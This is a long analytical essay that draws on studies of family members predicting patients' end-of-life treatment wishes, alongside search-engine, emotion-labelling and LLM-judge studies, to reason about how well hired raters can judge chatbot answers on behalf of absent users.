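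An emergency doctor deciding for a stranger is the closest medical equivalent to a rater judging a chatbot's answer. If the comparison holds, we can infer that raters should do worse than people who know the user, and that specific information about the user should help them more than general rating experience. But doctors have professional opinions about resuscitation, while raters choosing between two recipes have no equivalent, and the gap between relatives and strangers may be much smaller for choices like that.

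### Too much treatment or too little

Relatives are often thought to err towards keeping the patient alive. Batteux, Ferguson and Tunney (2020), in *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults*, observed this in 12 couples in Nottinghamshire, England. Participants imagined an illness that would be fatal without a burdensome treatment, and chose whether to accept the treatment, once for themselves and once for their partner. The chance of full recovery fell in steps from 90% to 10%. If the treatment failed, the patient would die, be left bedbound or be left unaware, depending on the scenario.

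On average, the minimum chance of recovery at which participants would accept treatment was about nine percentage points lower for their partner than for themselves. For example, someone who wanted at least a 50% chance for herself might accept 41% for her husband.

This was only partly an error of prediction, since a stand-in may correctly predict what a partner would choose and still choose something else. The researchers asked people to decide on their partner's behalf, without telling them to choose as the partner would. In interviews afterwards, most described trying to follow their partner's wishes, but several also admitted that they did not want to lose their partner. One participant who preferred treatment said, "I wouldn't want to be the one to say 'no'." Batteux and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people avoided a risk of death more strongly for others than for themselves,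 even when they predicted that the others felt the same way.

The Wisconsin couples, who were asked to predict their spouses' choices, showed hardly any bias towards treatment. In the pain scenario, 80.2% predicted that their spouse would want to stop treatment, and 79.9% of spouses did. Individual mistakes were common, but they nearly cancelled out. In the cognitive scenario, 90.7% predicted that their spouse would want to stop, slightly fewer than the 92.5% who did. In the stroke study by Bryant and colleagues, surrogates erred in the opposite direction, refusing experimental treatments that patients wanted.

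The direction of surrogates' errors may also differ between groups. The dementia review describes a study of 64 pairs in which surrogates who had done little planning with the patient tended to choose too little treatment if they were Black and too much if they were White. In *End-of-life care values and treatment preferences among Japanese breast cancer patients*, 51.5% of relatives chose prolonging life as a priority, compared with 37.2% of patients, and 58.6% of relatives chose not being a burden, compared with 75.2% of patients. Several of the dementia studies also found that surrogates underestimated how much patients cared about certain things, including not being a burden.

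Surrogates' answers vary too much for a standard correction. There is even less reason to assume that raters share the bias found in a particular group of relatives, so a developer would have to measure the direction of any bias among its own raters and users.

### Answering for oneself

Very different studies have found that people make errors by projecting their own preferences onto others. Moorman and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Fagerlin and colleagues (2001), in which surrogates' own preferences explained more of the variation in their predictions than the patients' actual preferences did.

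Their own analysis found the same. They used a statistical model that treats each person's answers in the two scenarios as imperfect signs of an underlying preference, so that a careless answer would not count as a settled wish. In the version of the model that fitted best, people's own preferences influenced their guesses about their spouse as strongly as their answers for themselves. The spouse's actual preference had less influence on those guesses.

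This could happen in at least two ways. People may assume that someone close to them thinks as they do, which is reasonable after forty years of marriage and often true. Or they may imagine what they would want if they were ill and then adjust for how the other person differs, in which case any mistake about their own future feelings carries over into the prediction. The survey did not separate these explanations, and both may be correct.

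In *Patient and Surrogate Disagreement in End-of-Life Decisions*, Marks and Arkes (2008) examined whether surrogates who wrongly predicted the wishes of seriously ill hospital patients were projecting their own. They studied 144 patient-surrogate pairs in which the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient wanted resuscitation, and 294 in which the surrogate was wrong about whether the patient would prioritize longer life over pain relief. The wrong prediction matched what the surrogate wanted for the patient in 62.5% of the resuscitation errors and 88.4% of the others.

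The 88.4% is striking, but the 62.5% is weaker evidence than it looks, because many matches would occur by chance with only two options. The influence could also run in the opposite direction, since a daughter who wrongly believes that her father wants resuscitation may want it for him for that reason.

The interviews by Batteux and colleagues suggest that projection leads to errors when people judge how much risk their partner would accept. Most couples agreed that they would rather die than live with severe impairment, and knew this about each other. But they differed on what chance of recovery was worth taking. Some would accept 10%, some would go no lower than 50%, and others wanted 80% or more. Participants found their partner's cut-off hard to judge and probably often used their own. Their choices were about 15 percentage points less accurate when failure meant surviving with an impairment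 than when it meant death. A stand-in can therefore know a person's values quite well and still make the wrong decision by misjudging the person's tolerance for risk.

### When projection helps

People can sometimes predict others' attitudes better by relying more on their own. In Hoch (1987), *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, people predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, the average student at their graduate school, or their own spouse. Hoch then calculated how much weight each person should have given to their own attitudes. Although participants already assumed a lot of similarity, 65% would have predicted better by relying on their own views even more.

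Among people predicting for consumers in general, 63% relied too much on themselves, compared with 24% of those predicting for a spouse and 16% of those predicting for fellow students. People often had other information about whoever they were predicting for, but they had trouble picking out the useful parts and applying them consistently.

Projecting one's own views onto a patient can be more accurate than relying on the patient's past remarks. Suppose a woman's own view matches her husband's on 70% of questions, and the remarks she remembers him making point to the right answer on 60%. If the two sources err independently, her view will be right and the remarks wrong in 0.70 × 0.40 = 28% of all cases, and the reverse will be true in 0.30 × 0.60 = 18%. When the two conflict, she should go with her own view, which is right 61% of the time. If her views matched his only half the time, they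 would not help her predict his, and she should rely on the remarks.

The Wisconsin survey adds to Hoch's argument. In the cognitive scenario, people would have done just as well by giving their own preference as by trying to predict their spouse's. In the pain scenario, they would have done about three points worse. Projection was therefore passable, but the majority guess was clearly more accurate in both scenarios.

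Much of projection's success in that survey came from the popularity of one answer. If predictors had given their own preference about the pain scenario as their prediction, those who wanted to stop treatment would have been right about 82% of the time, and those who wanted to continue about 29%. Projection works well only for stand-ins with common views, and those with unusual views may not know that their views are unusual.

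Marriage added surprisingly little to agreement. In the pain scenario, actual couples agreed 70.8% of the time, while two people paired at random from the survey would have agreed about 67% of the time. A spouse's own preference is therefore only slightly better than a random respondent's for predicting what a person would choose.

For AI ratings, this suggests that raters who go by their own taste may do little harm where nearly all users want the same thing, provided the raters resemble the users. Where users are split, raters who project their own taste will fail many of them. Applying findings about treatment choices to chatbot answers is again an inference, and Hoch's results are another reason for caution. His participants did well with people like themselves but overprojected onto the general public, and a rater usually doesn't know who the user is or how similar the two of them are.

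### Hypothetical choices and real ones

In nearly all of this research, participants who are healthy, or at least conscious, imagine a medical crisis. *When Life Imitates Art* (2014), a chapter on surrogate decisions at the end of life, compares such studies to the *Newlywed Game*, a television show in which couples guess each other's answers. It argues that researchers have been so fixated on whether surrogates "get it right" that they have overlooked how surrogates make decisions.

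The criticism has merit, because a real surrogate usually has a diagnosis to work with, a doctor to question and other relatives to consult, and a questionnaire provides none of these. Those advantages could make real decisions better than the studies suggest. Real surrogates may also choose not to follow a wish they predicted correctly. One Nottinghamshire participant said he would override his wife if she had asked for indefinite resuscitation on a dementia ward.

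However, Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that the hypothetical studies overstate how accurately surrogates predict patients' choices, because a frightened or grieving relative may find it harder to take in the medical facts and reason clearly about them. Batteux and colleagues' participants expected to have the same difficulty.

Some evidence comes from clinical care, though none of it settles the matter. Marks and Arkes found what looks like projection among surrogates of patients who were already seriously ill in hospital. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which patients' stated wishes matched the orders in their medical records only 30.2% of the time. That gap is far larger than the one in the surrogate studies, but it doesn't measure surrogates' accuracy, because orders can also differ from a patient's wishes when a doctor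 never asked about them or nobody wrote them down.

Earlier studies mostly recruited through clinics and told people the topic in advance, so they may have attracted people who had already thought about dying. Moorman and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the Wisconsin survey, a general study that had followed its participants since high school. Surrogates' errors are therefore unlikely to be caused by the clinic or by a crisis, though how accurate surrogates are in a real crisis remains unknown.

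## Whether closeness and conversation make the stand-in more accurate

Relatives get about a third of patients' choices wrong. Obvious things that might help are picking a closer relative, letting the patient pick, or having the two of them talk first. The 2006 review by Shalowitz and colleagues, which produced the 68% figure, found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than others, and that earlier discussion of the patient's wishes did not improve accuracy either.

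Some individual studies do report gains in accuracy, a few of them large. Developers can try similar approaches by looking for raters who know people like the users, letting users choose the raters, or having users tell raters what they want.

### Which relative to ask

When a married patient has not named a surrogate, most US states turn to the spouse. In a 2011 study by Parks, listed in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, spouses probably predicted patients' answers better than adult children did, but not by much. Across the 202 pairs, spouses' predictions differed from patients' answers by 0.10 points on average, and adult children's by 0.56 points. These averages mostly measure bias rather than accuracy, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Individual predictions were spread almost as widely among spouses (a standard deviation of 0.94) as among children (1.0).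 Combining the average with the spread gives a typical error of about 0.95 points for spouses and 1.15 for children.

In *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate*, Hammami, Abuhdeeb and colleagues (2019) compared 30 married couples, 30 pairs of a parent and an adult child, and 30 pairs of siblings at a hospital in Saudi Arabia. Most were healthy, and their average age was 35. Each person said whether each of four treatment outcomes would be acceptable: no longer recognizing family, responding only to pain, losing bowel control, and living in a nursing home until death. They then predicted their relative's answers.

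Spouses were the most confident, rating themselves 3.54 out of 4, compared with 3.30 for parents and children and 3.22 for siblings, but siblings were the most accurate. The table shows how often people were right about all four outcomes, their average accuracy on a single outcome, and what they would have scored by answering "unacceptable" every time. The last two columns are averages of the published figures for each outcome.

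| Pair | Right about all four | Right about a single outcome | "Unacceptable" for everybody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband and wife | 55% | 80% | 85% |
| Parent and child | 35% | 67% | 65% |
| Siblings | 67% | 82% | 86% |

Much of the siblings' success came from how often they agreed. About 86% of their answers were "unacceptable", so a sibling could do well without knowing anything in particular about a brother or sister. Parents' and children's answers were more divided and so harder to predict, but they were the only group to beat the majority guess. That margin is too small to mean much with 60 people, but the results don't show that children know their parents less well than siblings know each other.

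Participants also ranked 47 statements about dying, such as "I don't want to die alone", first for themselves and then as they thought their relative would. The average correlation between predicted and actual rankings was similar in all three groups. It was 0.42 overall and 0.26 after Hammami and colleagues adjusted for people's tendency to project their own views. Children predicted their parents' rankings somewhat better than parents predicted their children's (0.48 against 0.37). The paper labels those two figures as adjusted for projection, but they are too high to be consistent with the overall adjusted figure of 0.26 and are probably unadjusted.

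Wives may have a small advantage over husbands. In a 2008 study by Zettel-Watson of 249 pairs, also listed in the dementia review, wives predicted their husbands' choices correctly 74% of the time, and husbands predicted their wives' choices correctly 69% of the time. The gap was wider in a scenario about Alzheimer's disease, at 70% to 59%. But the men may have been easier to predict. Moorman and colleagues found no difference between husbands and wives among their 2,750 Wisconsin couples. In the Swiss survey, *I Wish I Knew*, men and women predicted treatment choices equally well, but women were slightly worse at judging whether something was broadly important to their partner.

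### Whether time together helps

Outside medicine, researchers have tested closeness on choices more like the ones raters make. Knowing someone at all seems to help a lot. In Hoch's 1987 study, predictions correlated 0.51 with actual attitudes when people predicted for a spouse, but only 0.08 when they predicted for the average American consumer. Greater closeness adds less. Swann and Gill (1997) asked people to predict preferences for activities such as cleaning a room, going to a bar or playing board games. The correlation was 0.57 for student dating couples and 0.44 for college roommates, and couples who had been together longer were no more accurate.

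But student couples have not been together long. *Older but not wiser* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd, 2010) compared 38 younger couples, together for about two years on average, with 20 older couples, together for about 41 years. Each person rated 40 dishes, 40 films and 38 kitchen designs on a four-point scale, then predicted their partner's ratings. The researchers chose fairly uncommon items, such as a Camembert omelette with chanterelles, so that people had to work out their partner's taste instead of remembering it.

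Older couples, married for forty years, predicted ratings less accurately than younger couples but were just as confident. They got 36.5% exactly right, compared with 42.2% for younger couples and the 25% expected from blind guessing. Both groups thought they had got about 62% right.

Partners in the older couples gave the same rating 34.3% of the time, so they would have scored only about two points lower if they had just repeated their own ratings instead of trying to predict. When older partners' tastes differed, their predictions were right 26.1% of the time, which is hardly better than chance, compared with 33.9% for younger couples. Older people's predictions also matched their own ratings more often, which suggests that they assumed too much similarity. Lerouge and Warlop (2006) had already found that couples with similar tastes predict each other better, as one would expect if people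 were projecting their own tastes onto their partners.

*Accuracy of Food Preference Predictions in Couples* (Scheibehenne, Mata and Richter, 2018), a much larger study, found that accuracy was higher in longer relationships, the opposite of the earlier result. In the study, 2,854 people in a representative German panel rated six foods each and predicted their partner's ratings. Age made no difference once the researchers accounted for relationship length. The earlier study could not separate age from relationship length because all of its long relationships were between old people.

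The choice of foods may also matter. The German panel rated familiar items such as honey, peanuts and licorice. After decades of shared breakfasts, a wife has probably seen whether her husband eats honey, but she can infer little from that about a Camembert omelette. If that explains the difference, couples learn facts about each other over time without getting better at predicting anything new. The overall link between time together and accuracy is weak in any case. The German researchers cite a meta-analysis of 27 studies that found no correlation between relationship length and accuracy, and a study of newlyweds whose accuracy did not improve over four years.

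Relationship quality predicts a stand-in's accuracy no better than relationship length does. Moorman and Inoue surveyed 1,075 American couples aged 18 to 64 for *Romantic Relationship Quality and Knowledge of a Partner's End-of-Life Preferences*. Participants imagined a serious illness with severe pain and rated, from 0 to 10, how much treatment they and their partner would want. Only 29% of women and 26% of men guessed their partner's exact rating.

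Both partners made more errors when the woman rated the relationship highly and fewer when the man did. When the researchers added the two ratings together, the total had no significant association with accuracy. They were testing two theories. One was that happy couples cooperate and so learn each other's wishes, and the other was that happy couples idealize each other and can't face the thought of loss. Moorman and Inoue see support for both, but a single survey with opposite results for men's and women's ratings is weak evidence for either.

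### Letting the patient choose

People presumably pick a surrogate with some care, and they know things about their relatives that a legal ranking ignores. A woman might name her sister instead of her husband because he would never agree to stop treatment.

In the Wisconsin survey, about 30% of the spouses had legally appointed their partner to make medical decisions for them, while others had appointed someone else or nobody. Moorman and colleagues found no difference among the three groups in how accurately partners predicted the spouses' wishes or how much they relied on their own preferences. When people did not appoint their partner, the reason was apparently not that the partner knew them less well.

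The researchers treated the groups as different only if separate estimates for each fitted the data much better than shared ones. With about 2,000 couples, this standard is much stricter than an ordinary significance test, so they may have missed a small advantage. A large advantage is unlikely, especially since Shalowitz and colleagues' review reached the same conclusion from other studies. In Bryant and colleagues' stroke study, the emergency patients had also chosen their own surrogates, who did worse than the majority guess.

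One reason may be that people do not always want accuracy. Moorman and colleagues cite research in which some patients appointed a surrogate to have their wishes followed strictly, while others preferred not to make the decisions themselves. If a father appointed his daughter for the second reason, she may be doing what he hoped when she departs from his stated wishes. Being able to choose a surrogate may matter a lot to patients even if it does not make surrogates more accurate, and Shalowitz and colleagues called for research on such benefits.

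### Talking beforehand

The best evidence that talking helps comes from Sulmasy's 1998 study of 300 patients and their surrogates, as reported in the dementia review. When the patient and surrogate had discussed end-of-life care in detail, the odds of a correct prediction were 1.89 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.56 to 2.28). If surrogates who had not had such a talk were right 60% of the time, those who had would be right about 74% of the time. An earlier study by Sulmasy, with 50 pairs, also linked prior discussion to higher accuracy.

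The 1998 study found an even stronger association in the opposite direction. Surrogates with previous experience of life-sustaining treatment had 0.41 times the odds of being right compared with those without it. If those without it were right 70% of the time, those with it would be right about 49%. Perhaps someone who has watched a relative die on a ventilator forms a strong view of ventilators and has trouble setting it aside. Moorman and colleagues describe something similar in a study of cancer, in which women felt they knew more about the illness than men did and relied more on their own preferences when predicting, but both explanations are guesses.

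*Advance directives as acts of communication* (Ditto, 2001) reports a randomized trial of 401 outpatients aged 65 or over and the surrogates they had chosen, mostly spouses and children. The surrogates predicted whether the patient would want each of four treatments in nine illness scenarios. One group did this without help. In the other four, the patient first completed an advance directive and the surrogate read it. These four groups differed in whether the directive covered specific scenarios or the patient's general values, and in whether the pair discussed it.

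None of the four did significantly better than the control group, in any scenario or for any treatment, even though the surrogates had just read what the patient had written. The trial could have missed a gain of three or four percentage points, but it is very unlikely to have missed one as large as the 14 points in the example above. It had about 80 pairs in each group, and in Zettel-Watson's study individual surrogates' accuracy had a standard deviation of about 16 points. If the spread was similar here, chance alone would seldom produce a gap of more than five points between two groups.

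The Wisconsin results agree with the trial. Half of the spouses said they had discussed their treatment wishes with their partner. Moorman and colleagues found that those partners were no more accurate than the rest and projected just as much.

### Why the trial and the earlier studies disagree

Sulmasy compared patients who had talked to their surrogates with patients who had not, and the two groups probably differed in other ways. In the same study, surrogates were more accurate when the patient or the surrogate had finished high school, and when the patient had private insurance. People with more education may be both more likely to plan ahead and better at answering questions about hypothetical illnesses. If so, the conversations themselves may not have made surrogates more accurate.

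The association could also come from patients with firm opinions, who have more reason to bring the subject up and may be easier to predict even if they never do. In *Older but not wiser*, Scheibehenne and colleagues found that people correctly predicted 43.8% of their partner's strong likes and dislikes, compared with 37.7% of the milder ones.

Memory is also a problem. In Fried's 2017 study of 350 pairs, patients and surrogates agreed only about 75% of the time on whether they had taken part in various kinds of planning. A patient whose wife obviously understands him may also be more likely to say they have discussed his wishes. Her accuracy would then lead to the report of a conversation, rather than the other way round.

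Ditto's trial avoids these problems because it randomly assigned who talked. But it may understate what conversation can do. Moorman and colleagues point out that the people most likely to take part in Ditto's research had already planned for the end of life and thought planning important. Many in the control group may have had the conversation years before. A talk arranged by researchers is also quite unlike how families usually learn a relative's wishes. In one set of interviews in the dementia review, 23 people caring for relatives with dementia described picking up the person's wishes from many ordinary conversations over the years, but nobody checked whether they had understood correctly.

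Moorman and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of benefit, which is that a patient's stated wishes may be out of date. They cite a finding that a quarter of participants changed their treatment preferences within two years. Outdated wishes could explain the result for the Wisconsin couples, some of whom may have talked long before the survey, but not the result for surrogates who read a directive and then made their predictions. Projection fits both cases better. Moorman and colleagues also cite interviews in which some surrogates knew they were assuming the patient was similar to them, and sometimes preferred this to relying on a conversation or a living will.

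On balance, the trial deserves more weight. Telling a relative what you want probably improves their predictions by a few points at most, unless the conversation goes deeper than the ones Ditto arranged.

### What conversation does change

Talking makes surrogates less likely to say they don't know. *Spouses' Effectiveness as End-of-Life Health Care Surrogates* (Moorman and Carr, 2007) reanalyzed the Wisconsin data with "don't know" as a separate answer. In the pain scenario, 62% of partners were right about their spouse's preference, 22% were wrong and 16% were unsure. Partners were less often unsure if their spouse had discussed preferences with them, but no kind of planning lowered the odds of an error.

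Suppose conversation leads half of the partners who said "don't know" to give an answer, and they are right as often as the partners who had already answered. Out of every 100 partners, about six more would be right and two more would be wrong. The share of all partners who are right would rise from 62% to 68%, but accuracy among those who answer would stay at 74%. A researcher could report this as a success or as no effect, depending on how the study counts "don't know".

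Conversation also makes people more confident. In Ditto's trial, discussion made pairs feel more comfortable and think the surrogate understood better, but only if the patient had not completed a directive before the study. *On the Likelihood of Surrogates Conforming to the Substituted Judgment Standard*, a 2019 study of couples by Batteux and colleagues, found that earlier discussions made people more confident that they were deciding correctly, but no more likely to choose what they predicted their partner would want.

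Feeling more at ease helps someone who may have to decide whether a husband lives or dies, but it is a poor sign of accuracy. In the Swiss survey, people who said they knew their partner's treatment wishes very well averaged about half a correct answer more, out of three questions, than people who said they knew them poorly or not at all. Part of this small gap is automatic, because respondents could answer "I have no idea" to the treatment questions, and that never counted as right. Among those who believed they knew their partner's wishes, 42% were wrong about where their partner wanted to die, about the same share as in the whole sample.

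### Listening, watching and comparing answers

A few methods with more structure have had better results, all in small studies. In a 1997 study by Matheis-Kraft with 60 pairs, surrogates who listened to patients discuss their values with a researcher predicted the patients' choices more accurately than surrogates who did not. Moorman and colleagues also mention a successful trial in which a health care provider led the discussion shortly before the patient's major surgery. An interviewer may ask questions that a married couple would skip, and a surrogate who is only listening has more chance to notice an unexpected answer.

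The most striking result comes from the 14-pair trial by Volandes, in which all eight surrogates who watched the dementia video got a perfect score. The trial was small, but luck is an unlikely explanation, because a gap that wide in the video's favour would occur only about 1.5% of the time if the video made no difference. However, there were only three kinds of care to choose from, and we can't tell what the surrogates learned. The video may have helped them see the patient's point of view. It may also have made one answer look so obviously right that nearly everybody gave it, in which case the surrogates would have scored well without knowing the patient any better.

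In a 2022 study, Towsley recorded nursing home residents talking about their preferences and compared what they said with the answers of relatives and staff. The match was 43% in a control group, 58% in a group that received the intervention early, and 66% in one that received it later. These figures are rough because there were only 36 residents, but unlike a film about dementia, a recording of a resident speaking gives information about that individual.

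The team behind the dementia review used a method that shows relatives where their predictions are wrong. The patient fills in a guide to their values and wishes, the relative separately fills in the same guide as they think the patient would, and the two then compare answers so the patient can explain any mistakes. Seven couples or families recorded these conversations, which had a median length of about 14 minutes. The researchers studied how people reached an understanding and did not test whether later predictions improved. There is some reason to expect improvement, since Scheibehenne and colleagues cite research in which even small amounts of feedback made people better at predicting others.

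The same review concludes that taking part in planning makes surrogates more accurate, citing five studies in support. It omits Ditto's trial, which was larger than any of the three experiments it includes on improving surrogates' understanding. That omission is a reason for caution about the promising results above.

### Choosing and briefing raters

No experiment with relatives shows directly what works for raters, so what follows is inference.

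Closeness to users is probably a weak basis for choosing raters. Hoch's figures suggest that some acquaintance is clearly better than none, but beyond that point neither time together nor a good relationship reliably made people more accurate. When similar people predicted each other well, it was often because most of them wanted the same thing. A rater who shares a user's background may likewise predict common preferences well and miss unusual ones, but this needs to be tested directly on raters. Raters' confidence is an even weaker basis for choosing them. A developer would do better to test how many of users' real choices applicants can predict, and how many of the unusual ones.

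Ditto's trial tested people who already knew the patient well, so it is weak evidence against briefing raters. In the study by Coppola and colleagues, specific written wishes gave some help to hospital doctors who did not know the patients. A rater usually knows even less about the user, and so may gain more from a briefing.

A briefing should give the rater information relevant to the choice at hand. If a user prefers short answers without code comments, the rater needs to know that, and a general description of the user's job and personality may be no substitute. The German couples' success with everyday foods supports this, if it came from remembered facts. The briefing should also show when the user stated each preference, because old ones may no longer hold.

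Telling raters to imagine themselves in the user's place could backfire. If people already start from what they would want themselves, the instruction encourages that habit without giving them any information about how the user differs from them. Raters who know a subject well may need to be especially careful if Sulmasy's finding about experienced surrogates carries over, because a programmer who dislikes long explanations could easily forget that a beginner wants them.

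The developer could easily add feedback by showing the rater, after each practice item, which answer the user chose and the user's reason, if there is one. This copies the method of comparing answers without requiring the rater and user to meet.

Any such briefing needs a randomized test, as Sulmasy's results did, because raters who read instructions closely may be better raters anyway. The developer would randomly assign raters to receive the briefing or not, then score everyone against users' own choices. Detecting an improvement in accuracy from 65% to 70% would take roughly 1,400 judgments in each group, and more if each rater makes many of them. Asking raters whether they understand the users better would be much quicker, but in Ditto's trial that kind of measure improved while accuracy did not.

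## How well hired raters judge for absent users

Researchers have also tested raters directly. They compare first-person labels, given by the people whose queries, feelings or preferences are in question, with third-party labels, given by outsiders judging the same things. Some of the earliest comparisons come from web search, and later studies cover emotions, opinions and chatbot replies.

### People judging their own searches

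In 2008, Bailey and colleagues sorted judges of search results into three groups. Gold judges had created the search topic, silver judges were experts on it, and bronze judges were neither creators nor experts. *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners* (Chouldechova and Mease, 2013) reports that silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did.

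Chouldechova and Mease then ran a much larger test at Google. Over 19 weeks, paid assessors looked through their own search histories and contributed 23,530 queries they had typed for personal reasons. Assessors later saw a query with two sets of ten results side by side, and picked the set they would prefer if they were "the user issuing the query". Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors chosen at random. The screen didn't show whose query it was, so owners could recognize their own only from memory.

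In five of the six experiments, the researchers knew which set was better on average, because they had made the other one by worsening Google's ranking. Each assessor's choice was scored +1 for the better set, 0 for no preference and −1 for the worse set. The last two columns of the table show how many assessors it would take to establish, at the usual 95% confidence level, that one set was better.

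| Experiment | What made one set worse | Owners significantly better? | Owners needed | Others needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Results 42–50 replaced results 12–20 | Yes | 19 | 24 |
| 2 | Two high results swapped with two lower ones | Yes | 191 | 322 |
| 3 | Results 11 and 12 moved up to second and third place | No | 60 | 60 |
| 4 | Result 21 inserted in fifth place | No | 1,381 | 1,545 |
| 5 | Google searched without the query's third word | Yes | 24 | 43 |
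| 6 | A real change Google was considering (better set unknown) | Owners' scores differed significantly | – | – |

Using owners would therefore save between 0% and 44% of the assessors. That sounds like a large advantage, but the difference in scores behind it was small. The number of assessors needed depends on the square of the average score:

assessors needed = (1.96 × standard deviation of scores / average score)²

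If owners averaged 0.14 and others averaged 0.10, with the same standard deviation, an experiment using owners would need only about half as many assessors. In the five experiments, owners' average scores were 0.003 to 0.049 points higher than other people's. Even the largest gap could arise if, in every hundred answers, owners were correct in about five cases where others had no preference, or in two or three where others were wrong.

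The experiments also counted an answer as right if it picked the set that was better on average, whether or not it matched the owner's choice. For a particular query, the owner may have had good reason to prefer the other set. The results therefore can't be compared with the surrogates' 68% accuracy, but they do show that owners know something outsiders don't.

Owners might also have favoured results they remembered seeing on Google, but this is unlikely to fully explain their advantage. In Experiment 1, they did better even though neither set of results looked like Google's usual first page.

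Outsiders' mistakes differed between experiments. In the first, they chose the worse set about as often as owners did but more often had no preference. In the fifth, they chose the worse set more often. A query such as "Chase Freedom Mastercard double warranty" had the word "Mastercard" removed, and someone who hadn't typed the query may not have known whether that word mattered. Choosing the worse set is the more harmful mistake in training data, because a wrong preference pushes the model in the wrong direction, while a missing one adds nothing.

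Experiment 6 had the most practical importance. Ordinary assessors had disliked a change Google was considering, while live traffic data looked fairly neutral. The query owners were also neutral, so they matched real users better than the ordinary assessors. Chouldechova and Mease could not reveal the change, and admit that this makes the example less convincing.

### Scoring labellers against real searchers

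Microsoft scored the labellers for its search engine, Bing, against people who were actually looking for something. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, describe how Microsoft collected labels from employees and contractors during their normal searches, and from members of the public who sent feedback. These searchers marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time of the search, which gave Microsoft about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller got a pair right by giving the preferred result the higher score.

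| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, trained and closely supervised | +19% | 5 times |
| Employees, mainly scientists and engineers working on search metrics | +24% | 8 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

Thomas and colleagues give only relative figures, but these still limit how accurate the typical crowd workers can have been. If GPT-4 was right 1.28 times as often as they were, they were right at most 78% of the time, because GPT-4 can't have been right more than 100% of the time. If they were right 70% of the time, GPT-4 was right about 90% of the time.

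The test may favour some labellers. Many of the searchers worked for Microsoft, so the employee labellers may have resembled them more than the crowd workers did. The test data also included descriptions of what each searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues say their labels would be less accurate for ordinary queries without such descriptions. Bing had chosen GPT-4's instructions by how well the resulting labels matched the searchers' own.

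One reason to take Bing's method seriously is that Bing selected its AI labeller for agreement with the people the labeller was standing in for. OpenAI screened the raters for InstructGPT partly for agreement with its own researchers, with what Coyne describes as a "soft" cut-off at 75%. When Bing retrained parts of its ranking system on the new labels and kept everything else the same, search quality improved by about as much as it normally did in six months.

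A separate experiment suggests that the selection would also work on new cases. Thomas and colleagues had GPT-4 label 3,000 documents from TREC, a long-running series of tests for search systems. The people who wrote the search topics had already labelled these documents. The researchers tried 32 versions of the instructions and split the documents in half 1,000 times. Each time, the version that did best on one half beat the plainest version on the other half.

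In the same experiment, giving GPT-4 a fuller account of what the topic's author wanted raised kappa by only 0.06 on average. Asking it to score a page's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall score raised kappa by 0.21. Rewording one prompt without changing its meaning produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72. How the task was set up therefore mattered more than what GPT-4 was told about the searcher, although most TREC queries probably require less guessing about the person than a request for advice does.

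People also have trouble matching the judgments of those who wrote the topics. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which crowd workers rejudged TREC documents and agreed with the original labels at a kappa of 0.24 to 0.52, while workers in a controlled lab reached 0.58. In another study they cite, assessors who saw the same document twice gave it the same label only 52% of the time, so some of the disagreement may come from inconsistency in the first-person labels.

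### Reading feelings and opinions

Outsiders can judge a searcher's preference to some extent because it partly reflects how good a page is. They have less evidence about what someone felt. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* collected 729 social media posts from 123 Americans, who marked which of 27 emotions each of their own posts expressed, or "neutral" if none. Three outsiders who shared the writer's age group, gender and race then labelled each post, as did three who differed on at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post.

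| Who labelled the posts | Share of the author's emotions they found | Share of their labels the author had also chosen | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with a different background | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |
| People with a similar background | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |

F1 combines the other two measures and equals 1 only when both are perfect. All figures are averages across emotions. The models found many more of the authors' emotions without making a larger share of false guesses, so they were not just selecting more emotions at random.

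Majority voting probably explains some of the models' lead. The human annotators disagreed enough that counting an emotion only when most of a group chose it discarded many of their correct answers. When annotators were scored individually and the results were averaged over posts, those with a similar background found 39% of the author's emotions and the others found 35%. These averages are not directly comparable with those in the table, but they suggest that voting discarded some emotions that individual annotators had noticed.

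Outsiders did well when the post named the feeling. Authors who marked "joy" had written "happy", and those who marked "gratitude" had written "thank you". Outsiders did badly when the wording held few clues to the feeling, as when one author introduced a pet with "Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and marked the post as expressing love, excitement and optimism. Posts from Reddit discussions were also hard, probably because the outsiders could not see the rest of the conversation. Many authors had chosen "neutral" for posts that sounded emotional.

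The authors' labels may contain mistakes too. The researchers found some that looked spurious but kept them, because nobody else can check what an author felt. Keeping them makes outsiders look somewhat worse than they are, but is unlikely to explain why outsiders missed most of the emotions.

A description of a person might help raters predict that person's opinions. In Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, human raters and language models read a profile of a real survey respondent, with details such as education, location, ethnicity and religion, and predicted which of two answers that person had given. On 300 questions, the majority vote of three human raters was right 63.3% of the time, and GPT-4 was right 62.3% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Single raters did worse than the majority vote.

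Both also stated how certain they were, from 1 to 100. The table counts a rating of 80 or more as high.

| Stand-in | Right when certain | Right when less certain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.2% (38 of 48) | 59.2% (149 of 252) |
| People | 71.4% (30 of 42) | 62.0% (160 of 258) |

Dong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 beats people on the cases it is sure about. With so few cases, the difference between GPT-4's 79.2% and people's 71.4% could easily be chance, and so could the difference between people's more and less certain answers. In a larger set of about 3,000 questions, GPT-4 was right 80% of the time when certain and 60% otherwise. The older GPT-3.5 was no more accurate when it claimed to be certain, so a developer has to check for each model whether its certainty predicts its accuracy.

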